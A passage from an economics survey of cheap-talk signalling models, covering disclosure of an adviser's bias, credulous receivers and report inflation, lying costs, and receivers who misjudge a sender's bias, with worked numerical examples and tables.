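If the bias is +0.04 or −0.04 with equal odds, the average bias is zero but its average size is 0.04. The receiver loses about 0.0016 when the bias is hidden and 0.013 when it is disclosed, close to the exact figures in the table. If the bias is either 0.02 or 0.06, the average bias and the average size are both 0.04, and hiding the bias adds only its variance, 0.0004, to her loss. Disclosure therefore matters little for small biases in the same direction. It does the most harm when biases are modest and cancel out, and the most good when their variance is large, as when a few senders are extremely biased and the rest are aligned with the receiver.

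The approximation breaks down for larger biases because the number of intervals changes in jumps and the receiver's loss when she knows the bias stops rising at 1/12. The example with biases of 0.09 and 0.24 lies in that range. A receiver deciding whether to support a disclosure rule therefore needs a fairly accurate idea of which biases are possible and how likely each one is, so that she can work out whether knowing the sender's bias would make her better off.

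These comparisons also hold the biases fixed. A disclosure rule might lead an adviser to give up a commission to avoid declaring it, and the receiver would then gain from having a less biased adviser. Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that there is room for stronger measures that reduce or remove the bias itself.

### Evidence, and more than one question

Li and Liu study an expert who can withhold evidence but not falsify it. He has an upward or downward bias of known size, and he sometimes knows nothing. When he stays silent, the receiver cannot tell whether he is ignorant or hiding something. If she does not know the direction of his bias and both directions are equally likely, she treats silence as neutral and chooses 1/2. If she knows that he is biased upward, she takes silence to suggest a low state and chooses a lower action. This gives an informed expert more reason to speak, but it misleads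 her when he knows nothing.

Li and Liu conclude that disclosure hurts the receiver when the bias is small and the expert is seldom informed, and helps her otherwise. "Seldom" can include an expert who knows the state 95 per cent of the time. With a bias of 0.12 and a uniform state, such an expert leaves her with a loss of 0.0085 if the direction of his bias is hidden and 0.0111 if she knows it. If he knows the state 99 per cent of the time, disclosure reduces her loss from 0.0054 to 0.0028. The expert always prefers not to disclose.

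In *Advisors with hidden motives* (2025), an adviser shows evidence about an object to a buyer who does not know how much she earns from the sale. Whether a rule that reveals her earnings makes her show more evidence depends on the curvature of the buyer's demand, meaning how the chance of a sale responds as the buyer's estimate of the object's value rises.

The strongest argument for letting the receiver know the sender's bias comes from senders who know about several things at once. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model, the sender's preferences do not depend on the state, so he could say nothing credible if there were only one question. In one of their examples, a news network knows how serious two scandals are. It wants the audience to think that both are serious, and it cares four times as much about the first, perhaps for partisan reasons. The network cannot credibly report that either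 scandal is serious, but it can credibly compare them if the audience knows the four-to-one weighting.

For example, suppose that the seriousness of each scandal is independently uniform between 0 and 1, and that the network reports only which side of a line through the centre of the square the pair falls on. The network has no reason to lie if the line is tilted so that both reports are worth the same to it. The audience's estimates are then about (0.44, 0.74) after one report and (0.56, 0.26) after the other, and both are worth 2.5 to the network (4 × 0.44 + 0.74 = 4 × 0.56 + 0.26 = 2.5). The audience learns a good deal about the second scandal but little about the first, which is the one the network wants to push.

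Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that such an equilibrium exists for any continuous preferences and any distribution over two or more dimensions. The construction uses the audience's knowledge of the weights to find the right line. Under mild conditions, an equilibrium still exists if there is a small enough chance that the sender has other preferences, and also if there are finitely many possible kinds of sender and more dimensions than kinds. None of these extra conditions is needed when the sender is known to have a fixed bias.

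### Can a sender announce his own bias?

A disclosure rule needs someone to enforce it, and often only the sender knows his bias. In *Communicating Bias*, a preliminary draft, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024) therefore ask whether he would reveal it voluntarily. In their game, the sender has one of two possible biases. He first makes a free, unverifiable statement about which one he has, then learns the state and sends a second message. If the receiver believes the statement, she and the sender play one of the partition equilibria for the bias he announced.

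The receiver can partly reward the sender for announcing his bias honestly, because she can respond to each announcement with a more or less informative equilibrium. Suppose the bias is either 0.04 or 0.12. If the sender announces 0.12, she responds with a two-interval equilibrium, the most intervals that a bias of 0.12 allows. If he announces 0.04, she can respond with an equilibrium of one to four intervals. The table gives the expected loss for a sender with each bias.

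| Intervals after "0.04" | Bias 0.12, honest | Bias 0.12, claims 0.04 | Bias 0.04, honest | Bias 0.04, claims 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.098 | 0.085 | 0.034 |

With two or more intervals after "0.04", the sender whose bias is 0.12 does better by lying. With only one interval, he becomes honest, but the sender whose bias is 0.04 has a reason to lie. None of the four responses makes both senders honest.

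Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this happens for any two different biases. Let the lower bias be l and the higher one h, and let the announcements lead to equilibria with n and m intervals. They write down each sender's loss from honesty and from lying, and add up the two conditions for honesty. The result is

(h − l)²(2 − 1/n − 1/m) ≤ 0,

which is impossible unless n and m are both 1, so that the receiver ignores everything the sender tells her about the state.

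The same conclusion follows from the average action each sender gets. An announcement gives the sender a menu of actions, the ones the receiver takes in the equilibrium that follows. As his bias β rises, his expected loss from a given menu rises at the rate 2(1/2 + β − A), where A is the average action he gets from it. A sender who announces his true bias gets an average of 1/2, as in any equilibrium with a known bias. A more biased sender who uses the menu for l picks the higher actions more often and so gets more than 1/2, while a less biased sender who uses the menu for h gets less than 1/2.

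As the bias rises from l to h, the loss from the menu for l grows more slowly than the loss from the menu for h. If a sender with bias l likes his own menu at least as much as the menu for h, a sender with bias h must strictly prefer the menu for l, and he will lie to get it. This version also covers the case, left out of the draft's formulas, where the more biased sender never uses the lowest message on the other menu, as happens with four intervals in the table. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also show that the receiver cannot solve the problem by choosing her response at random.

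Two competing senders can reveal their biases. In the draft's first example, each of two experts has a bias of 1/6 or 1/5 and wants the receiver to hire him. If they announce the same bias, she picks one at random and plays a two-interval equilibrium with him. If they announce different biases, she hires the one who announced 1/6 but ignores his advice (the babbling equilibrium). An expert with a bias of 1/5 who claims 1/6 therefore wins the job against an honest rival with the same bias, but has no influence. Honest announcements are an equilibrium when between 61 and 81 per cent of experts have the larger bias.

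This honesty hurts the receiver whenever the announcements differ, because she then learns nothing about the state. If 70 per cent of experts have the larger bias, her loss is 0.069, compared with 0.057 if she hires an expert at random and nobody announces anything. The draft acknowledges that this kind of equilibrium serves her poorly, but it gives another example in which she gains. In that example, she can commit to a public lottery that picks the more biased expert 65 per cent of the time when the announcements differ.

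That second example does not show a gain for the receiver. The biases in it are 0.072 and 0.2, and between 7 and 9 per cent of experts have the larger one. The draft compares its result to an equilibrium with two messages and no announcements, but by its own formula two messages are the maximum only when more than about 12 per cent of experts have the larger bias. With 8 per cent, there is also an equilibrium with three messages and no announcements. The receiver's loss is 0.0261 with three messages, 0.0269 with announcements and 0.0281 with two messages, so she does best in the three-message equilibrium, where nobody announces a bias. Other numbers might still produce a gain. The draft establishes that competition can make experts reveal their biases, but its examples do not show that the receiver benefits.

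### Delegating, or asking a second expert

A receiver who cannot learn the sender's bias may prefer to let him make the decision. He would then choose x + b in every state, and her loss would be b². If she knows the bias, this is better than any informative talk, since her loss from talk with two or more intervals is always more than b². It is also better than babbling if b is below 0.29. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Dessein concluded that delegation is better. But Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, found that a receiver who is uncertain about the bias may do better to keep control and ask for advice.

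The example with an upward or downward bias shows how this can happen. The receiver still loses b² if she delegates, but only b² − (4/3)b³ in the finest talk equilibrium. She does better with talk because she grants any request between b and 1 − b but refuses more extreme ones, which a sender with full authority would carry out. At b = 0.3 she loses 0.054 with talk and 0.09 with delegation.

A receiver who knows that the bias is upward could match this loss if she could bind herself to grant every request up to 1 − b and nothing higher. She can't do so by talk alone, because she would infer the exact state from the request and match the state instead. Knowing the bias harms her only because she cannot make binding rules.

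Delegation is much riskier when a few senders are extreme. If one sender in ten would always choose the action 1, the receiver's loss is 0.033 from delegating, compared with 0.019 from listening and then deciding.

The receiver might also consult a second expert. Suppose both experts know the state exactly, and nine in ten experts are aligned while the rest always send the top message. One aligned expert is enough to reveal a low state, so the receiver is misled about it only if both experts are biased, which has a one in a hundred chance. In this equilibrium her loss falls from 0.0192 to 0.0028, the same as with a single expert from a population in which 99 per cent are aligned.

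That calculation depends on both experts knowing the state. Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, studied two experts who are only partly informed and either moderately or extremely biased. A receiver who is worried enough about advice from extremely biased experts may do better to consult one expert than two. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite results both for and against consulting more experts. Li (2010) found that competition between experts with private biases helps the receiver, and that she should hear them simultaneously rather than in sequence or through a hierarchy. Quement (2016) found that the additional expert makes the receiver worse off when she hears two experts one after the other.

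Bourjade and Jullien (2011), in *The Roles of Reputation and Transparency on the Behavior of Biased Experts*, studied experts who favour one decision but also care about their reputation. In their model, revealing how strongly an expert is biased does not always lead him to reveal more information. The best policy in this model is to publish the expert's report and his name. Adding a second expert makes the first more inclined to report truthfully if their reports are public.

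## What happens when some receivers believe whatever they are told?

A credulous receiver takes messages literally, whereas one who is only unsure of the sender's bias can still correct for the exaggeration she expects on average.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study a cheap-talk game with both credulous and sophisticated receivers. The sophisticated receivers know the sender's bias and the share of receivers who are credulous, but the sender can't tell which kind he is talking to. If the state has no upper limit, the game has an equilibrium in which every sophisticated receiver learns the state exactly. This is impossible when all receivers are sophisticated and the sender has any positive bias. The credulous receivers are harmed in this equilibrium, because the sender misleads them in every state.

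### How far the sender inflates

Let q be the probability that the receiver is credulous, and let the state x be any real number. A message is now a number m that literally means "the state is m". The credulous receiver chooses the action m.

Suppose the sender inflates every report by a fixed amount k, so that in state x he reports x + k. A sophisticated receiver knows this, subtracts k and chooses x. To find k, consider what he would gain from some other report. If he reports m in state x, a sophisticated receiver chooses m − k and a credulous one chooses m. His expected loss is

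(1 − q)(m − k − x − b)² + q(m − x − b)².

This is a U-shaped curve in m, so the best report is the one at which its slope is zero:

(1 − q)(m − k − x − b) + q(m − x − b) = 0.

In equilibrium the best report has to be x + k. Putting that in for m gives −(1 − q)b + q(k − b) = 0, and therefore

k = b/q.

At this level of inflation, the sophisticated receiver's action is b too low for the sender and the credulous receiver's is too high. A slightly higher report would move the sophisticated receiver's action closer to what the sender wants and the credulous receiver's further away, and the two effects cancel. If credulous receivers are rarer, their actions must overshoot by more before the sender stops inflating his report.

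With a bias of b = 0.04 and a credulous share of q = 0.2, the sender adds 0.2 to every report. When the state is 0.50, he reports 0.70. Sophisticated receivers choose 0.50 and credulous ones choose 0.70, so the average action is 0.54, which is what he wants. For any state x and any positive q, the average action is x + b. When every receiver is sophisticated, the bias has no effect on the average action.

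How much that average matters to the sender depends on his audience. An analyst who publishes one forecast for the whole market may care only about the market's average response, in which case he gets his ideal outcome in every state. An adviser who faces a single client of unknown type gets a response of either 0.50 or 0.70, never the average of 0.54. His expected loss is b²(1/q − 1), or 0.0064 in this example. If he could commit to telling the truth, he would lose only b², or 0.0016, so he would like to commit whenever fewer than half of his clients are credulous.

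Kartik and colleagues point out that credulity can also explain why analysts' recommendations are too optimistic on average. Doubt about the sender's motives cannot explain this. In Morgan and Stocken's model, where investors are unsure of analysts' motives, biased analysts issue more optimistic recommendations than aligned ones, but investors' errors cancel out across analysts.

### Why credulity works like a cost of lying

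Dividing the sender's loss by 1 − q, which does not change his best report, gives

(m − k − x − b)² + [q/(1 − q)](m − x − b)².

The first term is the sender's loss in the ordinary cheap-talk game. The second term depends only on the state and the number he reports, however the sophisticated receiver interprets that number. It acts like a penalty that grows with the distance between his report and x + b, at a rate of q/(1 − q), or 0.25 when a fifth of receivers are credulous. Kartik showed that credulity fits into his model of lying costs in this way.

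A fine for misreporting, or a sender's dislike of lying, leads to a similar equilibrium. If a false report reduces the sender's payoff by r(m − x)² and all receivers are sophisticated, he inflates by b/r on an unbounded scale. With b = 0.04 and r = 0.25, that is 0.16. Inflation is 0.04 higher in the credulous case, because the sender's best report to credulous receivers is x + b rather than the truth. The main difference is that with a penalty the sender bears the loss and every receiver decodes the report correctly, whereas credulous receivers lose from the exaggeration.

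Inflation can start lower if the scale has a bottom. Kartik and colleagues study costly lying when the state can be any number from 0 upwards. The sender in state 0 reports the truth, because there is no lower state he needs to distinguish himself from. With b = 0.04 and r = 0.25, their formula gives inflation of 0.12 at a state of 0.1 and almost 0.16 at a state of 0.5.

### A scale with a top

Many scales, such as exam grades, star ratings and shares of a fixed budget, have a maximum. If the state lies between 0 and 1, a sender who wants to add 0.2 to every report cannot do so when the state is above 0.8, because the report would exceed 1.

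*Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) solves this version for a uniform prior and squared losses. It assumes that a credulous receiver who hears a number above the maximum possible value chooses the maximum. If she believed impossible numbers too, the sender could keep inflating the number, and the message would again fully reveal the truth.

In their equilibrium the sender reports x + b/q in low states and groups the high states into intervals. With b = 0.04 and q = 0.2, sophisticated receivers learn every state below 0.79 exactly. The sender uses one message for states from 0.79 to 0.815 and another for states above 0.815, both numbers very close to 1, perhaps "0.999" and "1". Credulous receivers react almost identically to the two messages, so the choice between them is cheap talk, and the upper interval is longer than the lower one by 4b, as in the standard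 game.

The pooled states span a length of 0.21 however long the scale is. On a scale from 0 to 10, that is about 2 per cent of states, so the model without a maximum is a good approximation if the scale is long compared with b/q. Kartik proved that some pooling at the top always remains if senders in the highest state lose least by telling the truth, even when lying carries a very large penalty. Senders have to exaggerate to separate themselves from those in lower states, and near the top they run out of higher claims.

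One weakness of this equilibrium is that it depends on how a receiver interprets a message she never expects. When b/q is 0.2, the sender never reports a number below 0.2. Ottaviani and Squintani assume that a receiver who heard "0.04" would conclude that the state is 1, the belief most likely to deter the sender. She might more naturally conclude that the state is 0. A sender in state 0 would then prefer to say "0.04", and inflation would start at 0.04 and rise from there. Credulous receivers would therefore lose less in low states than the formula implies.

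The partition equilibria of the standard game can also survive if few receivers are credulous. At b = 0.04 the sender could say "0.345" for every state between 0.18 and 0.51, and both kinds of receiver would choose 0.345, so he would deceive nobody. For this to be an equilibrium, he must not gain by saying "0.36" instead. In Ottaviani and Squintani's construction with q = 0.2, a sophisticated receiver who hears "0.36" concludes that the state is 0.341. The average action stays at 0.345, so the higher message only adds risk for the sender. Ottaviani and Squintani consider such beliefs implausible, because the receiver must assume that a sender who claims a bit more means a bit less. That is a fair reason to expect inflation instead, though it does not prove that people would settle on it.

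### Should anyone teach the credulous to be wary?

Ottaviani and Squintani found that warning people about biased advice can reduce the information the sender conveys, because the range of states he reveals shrinks as credulous receivers become rarer. Reducing his bias extends that range. The losses in the table are original calculations from their equilibrium, and the row with no credulous receivers gives the loss in the four-interval equilibrium of the standard game.

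| Bias | Share credulous | Added to each report | States revealed exactly | Sophisticated receiver's loss | Credulous receiver's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20% | 0.20 | below 0.79 | 0.0005 | 0.035 | 0.0074 |
| 0.04 | 10% | 0.40 | below 0.59 | 0.0021 | 0.117 | 0.0137 |
| 0.04 | none | not fixed | none | 0.0132 | none exist | 0.0132 |
| 0.02 | 20% | 0.10 | below 0.89 | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.0019 |

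Suppose a campaign teaches half of the credulous receivers to see through the sender, so that the credulous share of receivers falls from 20 to 10 per cent. For the people it reaches, the loss falls from 0.035 to 0.002, but everyone else is worse off. Receivers who were already sophisticated lose about four times as much as before, although still very little. Those who remain credulous lose more than three times as much, because the sender now exaggerates by 0.4. The average loss nearly doubles.

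If a campaign reaches everybody, all receivers lose 0.0132. That is much less than the 0.035 that credulous receivers lost before, but much more than the 0.0005 that the rest lost. The average loss is still higher than when a fifth of receivers were credulous. In that original situation, however, the credulous minority bears almost the whole loss, and the majority's precise information depends on the sender misleading that minority. Someone who cares most about the worst-off receivers would favour complete education and oppose the half-finished campaign. Halving the bias instead makes both groups better off, so it is the safer policy if it is available.

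A warning may also fail to make anyone sophisticated. Kartik and colleagues allow for partly naive receivers, who know that senders exaggerate but correct for it by a rule of their own instead of working out what the sender does. Suppose all of them subtract 0.1 from whatever they hear. If the scale is unbounded, the sender adds another 0.1 to his reports, and the receivers still choose x + 0.2. A rule of thumb that the sender knows about therefore does not protect receivers unless it changes his incentives.

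The puzzle also depends on the sender noticing that receivers have become warier. He holds back because of how many receivers he believes are credulous, and Kartik and colleagues note that he may be wrong about this. If he still believed after a successful campaign that a fifth were credulous, he would keep adding 0.2, and the newly educated receivers would gain without making anyone else worse off, provided they knew what he believed.

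At the other extreme, a receiver whom everyone knows to be credulous does well when the bias is small. The sender reports x + b, or 1 if x + b exceeds 1, and she does what he asks. At b = 0.04 her loss is 0.0016, compared with 0.0132 for a receiver whom everyone knows to be sophisticated. In effect she has delegated the decision to him, so he has no reason to be vague. Ottaviani and Squintani state as a general result that the credulous receiver does better than the sophisticated one, but this is not true for all the biases their equilibrium allows. The credulous receiver's loss is b² − (2/3)b³, which exceeds the babbling loss of 1/12 once b is above about 0.33, and a sophisticated receiver can always do at least as well as under babbling.

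Credulity also weakens the sender's incentive to reduce his bias. If all investors are sophisticated, an investment bank's bias only makes its research less informative, so the bank would gain from moving its analysts into a separate company. If some investors are credulous, a bank that cares about the market's average response gets exactly the response it wants and has no reason to move its analysts. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible argument for compulsory "Chinese walls" between research and investment banking. In their model, such a rule protects credulous investors and does not affect sophisticated ones, who decode the reports anyway.

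### Adding doubt about the sender

So far the sophisticated receivers have known the sender's bias. Suppose instead that they know only the odds of each possible bias, while a share q of receivers is still credulous. An original calculation shows what happens on a very long scale where every state is equally likely. Write β for the sender's own bias and β̄ for the average bias across senders. A sender with bias β then adds

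β + (1 − q)β̄/q

to his reports. Sophisticated receivers subtract the average inflation, β̄/q, and are left with an error of β − β̄.

For example, suppose nine in ten senders are aligned, the tenth has a bias of 0.12, and a fifth of receivers are credulous. The average bias is 0.012, so sophisticated receivers subtract 0.06 from every report. Biased senders add 0.168 to the true value x, and aligned senders add 0.048. An aligned sender wants every receiver to choose x, but if he reported x, sophisticated receivers would choose x − 0.06. He therefore inflates his report, which misleads the credulous receivers. Aligned senders cause about 40 per cent of the credulous receivers' total loss.

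A sophisticated receiver's expected loss is the variance of the sender's bias, which is 0.0013 here. Credulous receivers make coarse categories unnecessary, but full revelation is still impossible as long as the sophisticated receiver does not know which kind of sender she faces.

Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, studied a different kind of doubt. Some of her senders always tell the truth, like the honest analyst in Blanes i Vidal's model, some of her receivers believe whatever they are told, and the remaining players are strategic. The state again lies on a scale with two ends. In Chen's equilibria, strategic senders exaggerate, strategic receivers are sceptical, and messages cluster.

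Honest senders restrain the others in much the same way as credulous receivers do. Suppose a share h of senders is honest, the scale is again very long, and the strategic senders have a known bias b. A strategic sender then adds b/(q + (1 − q)h) to his reports. With b = 0.04 and q = 0.2, making a fifth of senders honest lowers the inflation from 0.2 to 0.11. Credulous receivers benefit because some reports are now true and the rest are less inflated. Sophisticated receivers lose some precision because they discount every report by 0.089, so they choose an action 0.089 too low after an honest report and 0.022 too high after a strategic one.

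Chen also found that a strategic receiver may respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action. Her response depends on the mix of honest and strategic senders behind each claim, and that mix need not improve as the claim gets bolder. A strategic sender may still make the bolder claim if he gains more from the credulous receivers than he loses from the strategic ones.

As honest senders and credulous receivers become very rare, Chen's equilibrium approaches the most informative partition equilibrium of the standard game, which is another reason to use that equilibrium as the benchmark. It also shows that the inflation b/q can grow without limit as q approaches zero only if the scale has no top.

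### Lying about what one will do

Unlike the senders above, who know a fact about the world, a sender may make claims about his own plans to an opponent who wants to frustrate them. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2003) begins with the Allies' decision to feint at Calais and land in Normandy on D-Day. If both sides reason perfectly and their interests are opposed, the defender learns nothing from an announcement of where the attack will come, so it is hard to see why anyone would feint. Crawford allows that some players on either side may reason less well. In some leading cases, he finds that the rational players exploit the others and are not fooled themselves.

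In an original example, an attacker chooses between two beaches, Calais and Normandy, and wins if he lands on the undefended one. He first announces "Calais", and a share q of defenders believe him and guard Calais. If q is 0.6, he lands in Normandy. Sophisticated defenders foresee this and guard Normandy, so he wins only against the credulous ones, 60% of the time. Without an announcement, he would win half the time.

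If q is 0.2, an attacker who always landed in Normandy would succeed only two times in ten, because sophisticated defenders would be waiting there. He would do better to land at Calais as announced. But sophisticated defenders would anticipate any fixed choice, so he has to choose a beach at random. Sophisticated defenders also randomise, guarding Calais three times in eight. The attacker wins half the time wherever he lands, just as he would without the announcement, and a credulous defender does no worse than a sophisticated one.

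A small credulous minority is therefore safe in this example. In the game with a biased adviser, the adviser exaggerates more when fewer receivers believe him, because he can make up for the lost believers by inflating his report further. The attacker can't tell a bigger lie because he has only two beaches to name.

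## What happens when the receiver is wrong about the sender's bias?

An investor may know that analysts exaggerate but misjudge how much a particular analyst does. Unlike the credulous receivers described by Ottaviani and Squintani, who take an inflated number at face value, this investor discounts it, but by the amount that would be right for the bias the investor wrongly assumes. The calculations below are original, apart from results credited to a source.

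### Equilibrium without a common prior

Up to this point, the sender and receiver have had a common prior, so the receiver has been right about how likely each bias is. Without a common prior, each side still plays a best reply to the other's rule but calculates it using its own prior.

*Quadratic Signaling with Prior Mismatch at an Encoder and Decoder* (Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) defines equilibrium this way for a sender and a receiver who want the same action but disagree about how likely each state is. The two need to know each other's rules, but not each other's beliefs. If the sender has to announce a reporting rule in advance and keep to it, however, he must know the receiver's beliefs to predict how she would respond to each rule he might announce.

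The definition also covers disagreement about the bias. Suppose the receiver is certain that b is 0.04 when it is 0.12. The sender's rule specifies what he would report with either bias, and the receiver may know the whole rule. She misreads his report because she applies only the part for 0.04. The sender sees the state and knows his own bias, so he does not need to assign probabilities to either.

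This kind of equilibrium is harder to defend than the ordinary kind. The usual defence is that players learn each other's rules through experience, but Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, concede that this defence is weaker when priors differ. A receiver who had watched enough advisers to learn how they report would probably also have learned how biased they are. The equilibrium can still arise from reasoning alone, if the receiver solves the game she thinks she is playing and the sender predicts her solution. The results below therefore fit a first meeting better than a long relationship.

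### Trusting a biased sender too much

A receiver who believes that b is 0.04 expects four messages and responds with the actions 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 and 0.755. The midpoints between neighbouring actions are 0.05, 0.22 and 0.55, and the sender moves up to the next message when the action he wants, x + b, passes a midpoint. If his true bias is 0.12, he never sends the first message, because he wants at least 0.12 even in state 0. He sends the second in states up to 0.10, the third from 0.10 to 0.43, and the fourth above 0.43. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the same reasoning for a sender who has lied about his bias and been believed.

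| True bias | Receiver's average action if she believes 0.04 | Her loss if she believes 0.04 | Her loss if she knows the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.039 | 0.061 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.127 | 0.083 |
| 0.55 or more | 0.755 | 0.148 | 0.083 |

If the true bias is between 0.04 and about 0.38, the receiver does better with her mistaken belief than she would if both sides knew the truth. Above 0.38, she would do better to ignore the sender. Her loss stops growing once the bias reaches 0.55, because the sender then sends the top message in every state and she never takes an action above 0.755.

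The sender gains as well, which is why he would understate his bias if she were ready to believe him.

The receiver's mistake helps her because it gives the sender less reason to be vague. If she knew that the bias was 0.12, he could tell her only whether the state was above or below 0.26. Because she discounts his words too little, he instead divides the scale into three intervals, at 0.10 and 0.43, which gives her more information. She misreads each interval by 0.04 to 0.08, but this adds only 0.003 to her loss.

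However, her actions are now too high on average, by 0.05 when the true bias is 0.12 and by 0.15 when it is 0.30. A finance ministry that underestimates its departments' bias might therefore judge individual projects more accurately but still overspend in total.

A formula covers every case in which the sender uses all the messages that she expects. Write g for the receiver's guess at the bias and N for the number of messages. Then

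receiver's loss = 1/(12N²) + g²(N² − 1)/3 + (1 − 1/N)(b² − g²).

The first two terms are the receiver's loss when the sender's bias really is g, and the last term corrects for his true bias, b. She would do best if he switched to a higher message at the midpoint between two neighboring actions, but he switches at a state that is b lower. Between those two points he picks the action that is worse for her, which adds b² times the gap between the actions to her loss. The gaps add up to 1 − 1/N.

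The true bias appears in this formula only as a square, so its direction doesn't affect the receiver's loss. Suppose she expects an upward bias of 0.12 but the sender has a downward bias of 0.12. She loses 0.035, the same as if she had been right, but her average action is 0.38 instead of 0.50.

### When the sender does not know about her mistake

So far the sender has known what the receiver believes. To separate the effect of her mistake from the effect of his knowing about it, suppose they use only the words "low" and "high" and the true bias is 0.12. The receiver may believe the bias is 0.04 or know it is 0.12, and the sender may think either is true of her.

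| | Sender thinks she believes 0.04 | Sender thinks she knows it is 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| She believes 0.04 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| She knows it is 0.12 | 0.027 | 0.035 |

The figures in the table are the receiver's losses. In both columns she does better if she knows the bias. In the bottom left cell she also knows that the sender underestimates her. She benefits when he thinks she trusts him, because he then says "high" only from 0.34 upwards, instead of from 0.26. If she trusts him too much and he does not realise it, he exaggerates as though she will allow fully for his bias. She then chooses 0.08 too high after either word, which raises her loss by 0.08 squared, or 0.0064.

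The receiver would therefore most like the sender to believe, wrongly, that she trusts him. He won't believe this for long if he can see what she does with his advice. A receiver who really is mistaken about his bias does not need to pretend, and her mistake works somewhat like a binding promise not to discount his advice any further. At a bias of 0.30, her best binding promise would be to grant every request up to 0.70, which gives her a loss of 0.054, while her mistaken belief gives her a loss of 0.061.

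Other errors can help in a similar way. Lee, Lim and Zhao (2023) find that when a receiver sticks too closely to her prior, she and the sender together can do better than the standard model allows. They attribute this to her stubbornness, which weakens her response to a message without corrupting its content. In a simple version with b = 0.12 and two words, a receiver who moves only nine tenths of the way from 1/2 to the right action loses 0.033 instead of 0.035, because the sender now switches to "high" at 0.28.

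In *Strategic communication of narratives*, Bauch and Foerster (2025) study a sender who tells the receiver how to interpret data that both can see, as when a politician explains the unemployment figures. The sender is always better off with a naive receiver, who ignores his motives, than with one who takes them into account. Sometimes the receiver would also prefer to be naive, because her wariness rules out interpretations that would have benefited them both.

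### Suspecting an honest sender

Overestimating the sender's bias, by contrast, never helps the receiver if she plays the most informative equilibrium for the bias she believes in and the sender knows this. It raises her loss unless the true bias is so large that he could tell her nothing anyway.

Suppose the receiver believes that b is 0.12, but the sender is in fact aligned with her. She will take only one of two actions, 0.13 or 0.63. The sender wants her action to match the state, so he sends the message for 0.13 in states below 0.38 and the message for 0.63 in states above it. Her loss is 0.028, but it could have been zero if she had known he was aligned. Nearly nine tenths of the loss comes from having only two actions. The rest comes from her correcting for a bias he doesn't have, which makes her action 0.06 too low after either message.

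The aligned sender has to exaggerate to be understood as well as possible. In state 0.45 he says "high", although the state is in the lower half of the scale, because "low" would lead the receiver to choose 0.13. If he did not know that she suspected him of bias, he would say "high" only in states above 0.50, and her loss would rise to 0.035.

Here, a receiver who trusts the sender too much does better than if she knew the sender's bias, and one who trusts him too little does worse. If she believes the bias is 0.04 when it is 0.12, her loss is 0.0135 lower than if she knew the true bias. If she believes it is 0.12 when it is 0.04, her loss is 0.0156 higher.

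If the receiver is certain that the sender's bias is 1/4 or more, she expects only babbling, so her loss is 0.083 even when the sender is perfectly aligned and knows the state exactly. No message can change her mind, because she gives probability zero to his being aligned, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

A possible loophole is a message that she thinks no sender would ever want to send. Say she is certain that b is 0.30. A sender with that bias always wants an action of at least 0.30, so he prefers 1/2 to anything below 0.10. If an aligned sender told her that things were very bad and she responded with 0.10, no sender with a bias of 0.30 would be tempted to imitate him. The aligned sender could use that message in every state below 0.30, and her loss would fall to 0.047. But Bayes' rule does not determine how to read a message that has probability zero, so the theory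 does not guarantee that she would respond with 0.10, and she might just as well decide that the sender was confused.

Even slight doubt about her own suspicion helps the receiver much more reliably. Suppose she thinks that 95 senders in 100 always want the highest possible action and the other five are aligned. In the equilibrium described earlier, in which biased senders always send the top message, an aligned sender can then report every state below 0.506 exactly, and her loss with him is 0.040. As the share she believes to be aligned shrinks towards zero, this loss rises only to 1/24, or 0.042, but it jumps to 0.083 when she rules out alignment. Most of the harm that a very suspicious receiver does to herself can therefore come from being certain that the sender is biased.

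### Misjudging how many senders are biased

A receiver may know what a biased sender would do but be wrong about how common such senders are. In the same equilibrium, her action c after the top message depends on the share p of aligned senders, so if she misjudges p, she chooses the wrong action.

If the receiver thinks that 99 senders in 100 are aligned when only half are, she chooses 0.91 after the top message, and her loss averages 0.125. It would be 0.057 if her belief were correct and 0.083 if she ignored every sender. If she holds the same belief when more than a third of senders are biased, she would do better to ignore them all. If she makes the opposite mistake, expecting half to be aligned when 99 in 100 are, she loses 0.024 instead of 0.003.

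Misplaced trust never helps in this example. Suppose she could commit to any highest action c that she liked. Her loss would be

p(1 − c)³/3 + (1 − p)[c³ + (1 − c)³]/3,

and the value of c that makes this smallest is 1/(1 + √(1 − p)), which is what she chooses in equilibrium when she has p right. An error in either direction therefore costs her something. The biased sender asks for the top whatever she does, so trusting him more does not make him more informative. In the example with a bias of 0.12, more trust led him to say more.

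A receiver who hopes to benefit from trusting too much is therefore relying on the sender's bias being moderate, which is hard for her to know if she has misjudged it.

### Disagreeing about the state

In most of the literature on different priors, the sender and the receiver disagree about the state, but each knows what the other thinks and neither is mistaken about the other's motives.

Kazıklı and colleagues prove that if the sender sees the state exactly and wants the same action as the receiver, full revelation is still an equilibrium when the two disagree about how likely the states are, provided that both regard the same sets of states as possible. The sender reports the state x, the receiver chooses x, and neither could do better. The receiver's opinion about which states were likely no longer matters once she knows which one occurred.

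It does matter when the evidence is incomplete. In the model of Che and Kartik, an adviser and a decision maker both want the action to match the state, but the decision maker expects the state to be 0 on average, while the adviser expects it to be μ. Each knows that the other disagrees. The adviser can work to find a piece of evidence, which equals the state plus noise. He may hide what he finds but cannot falsify it.

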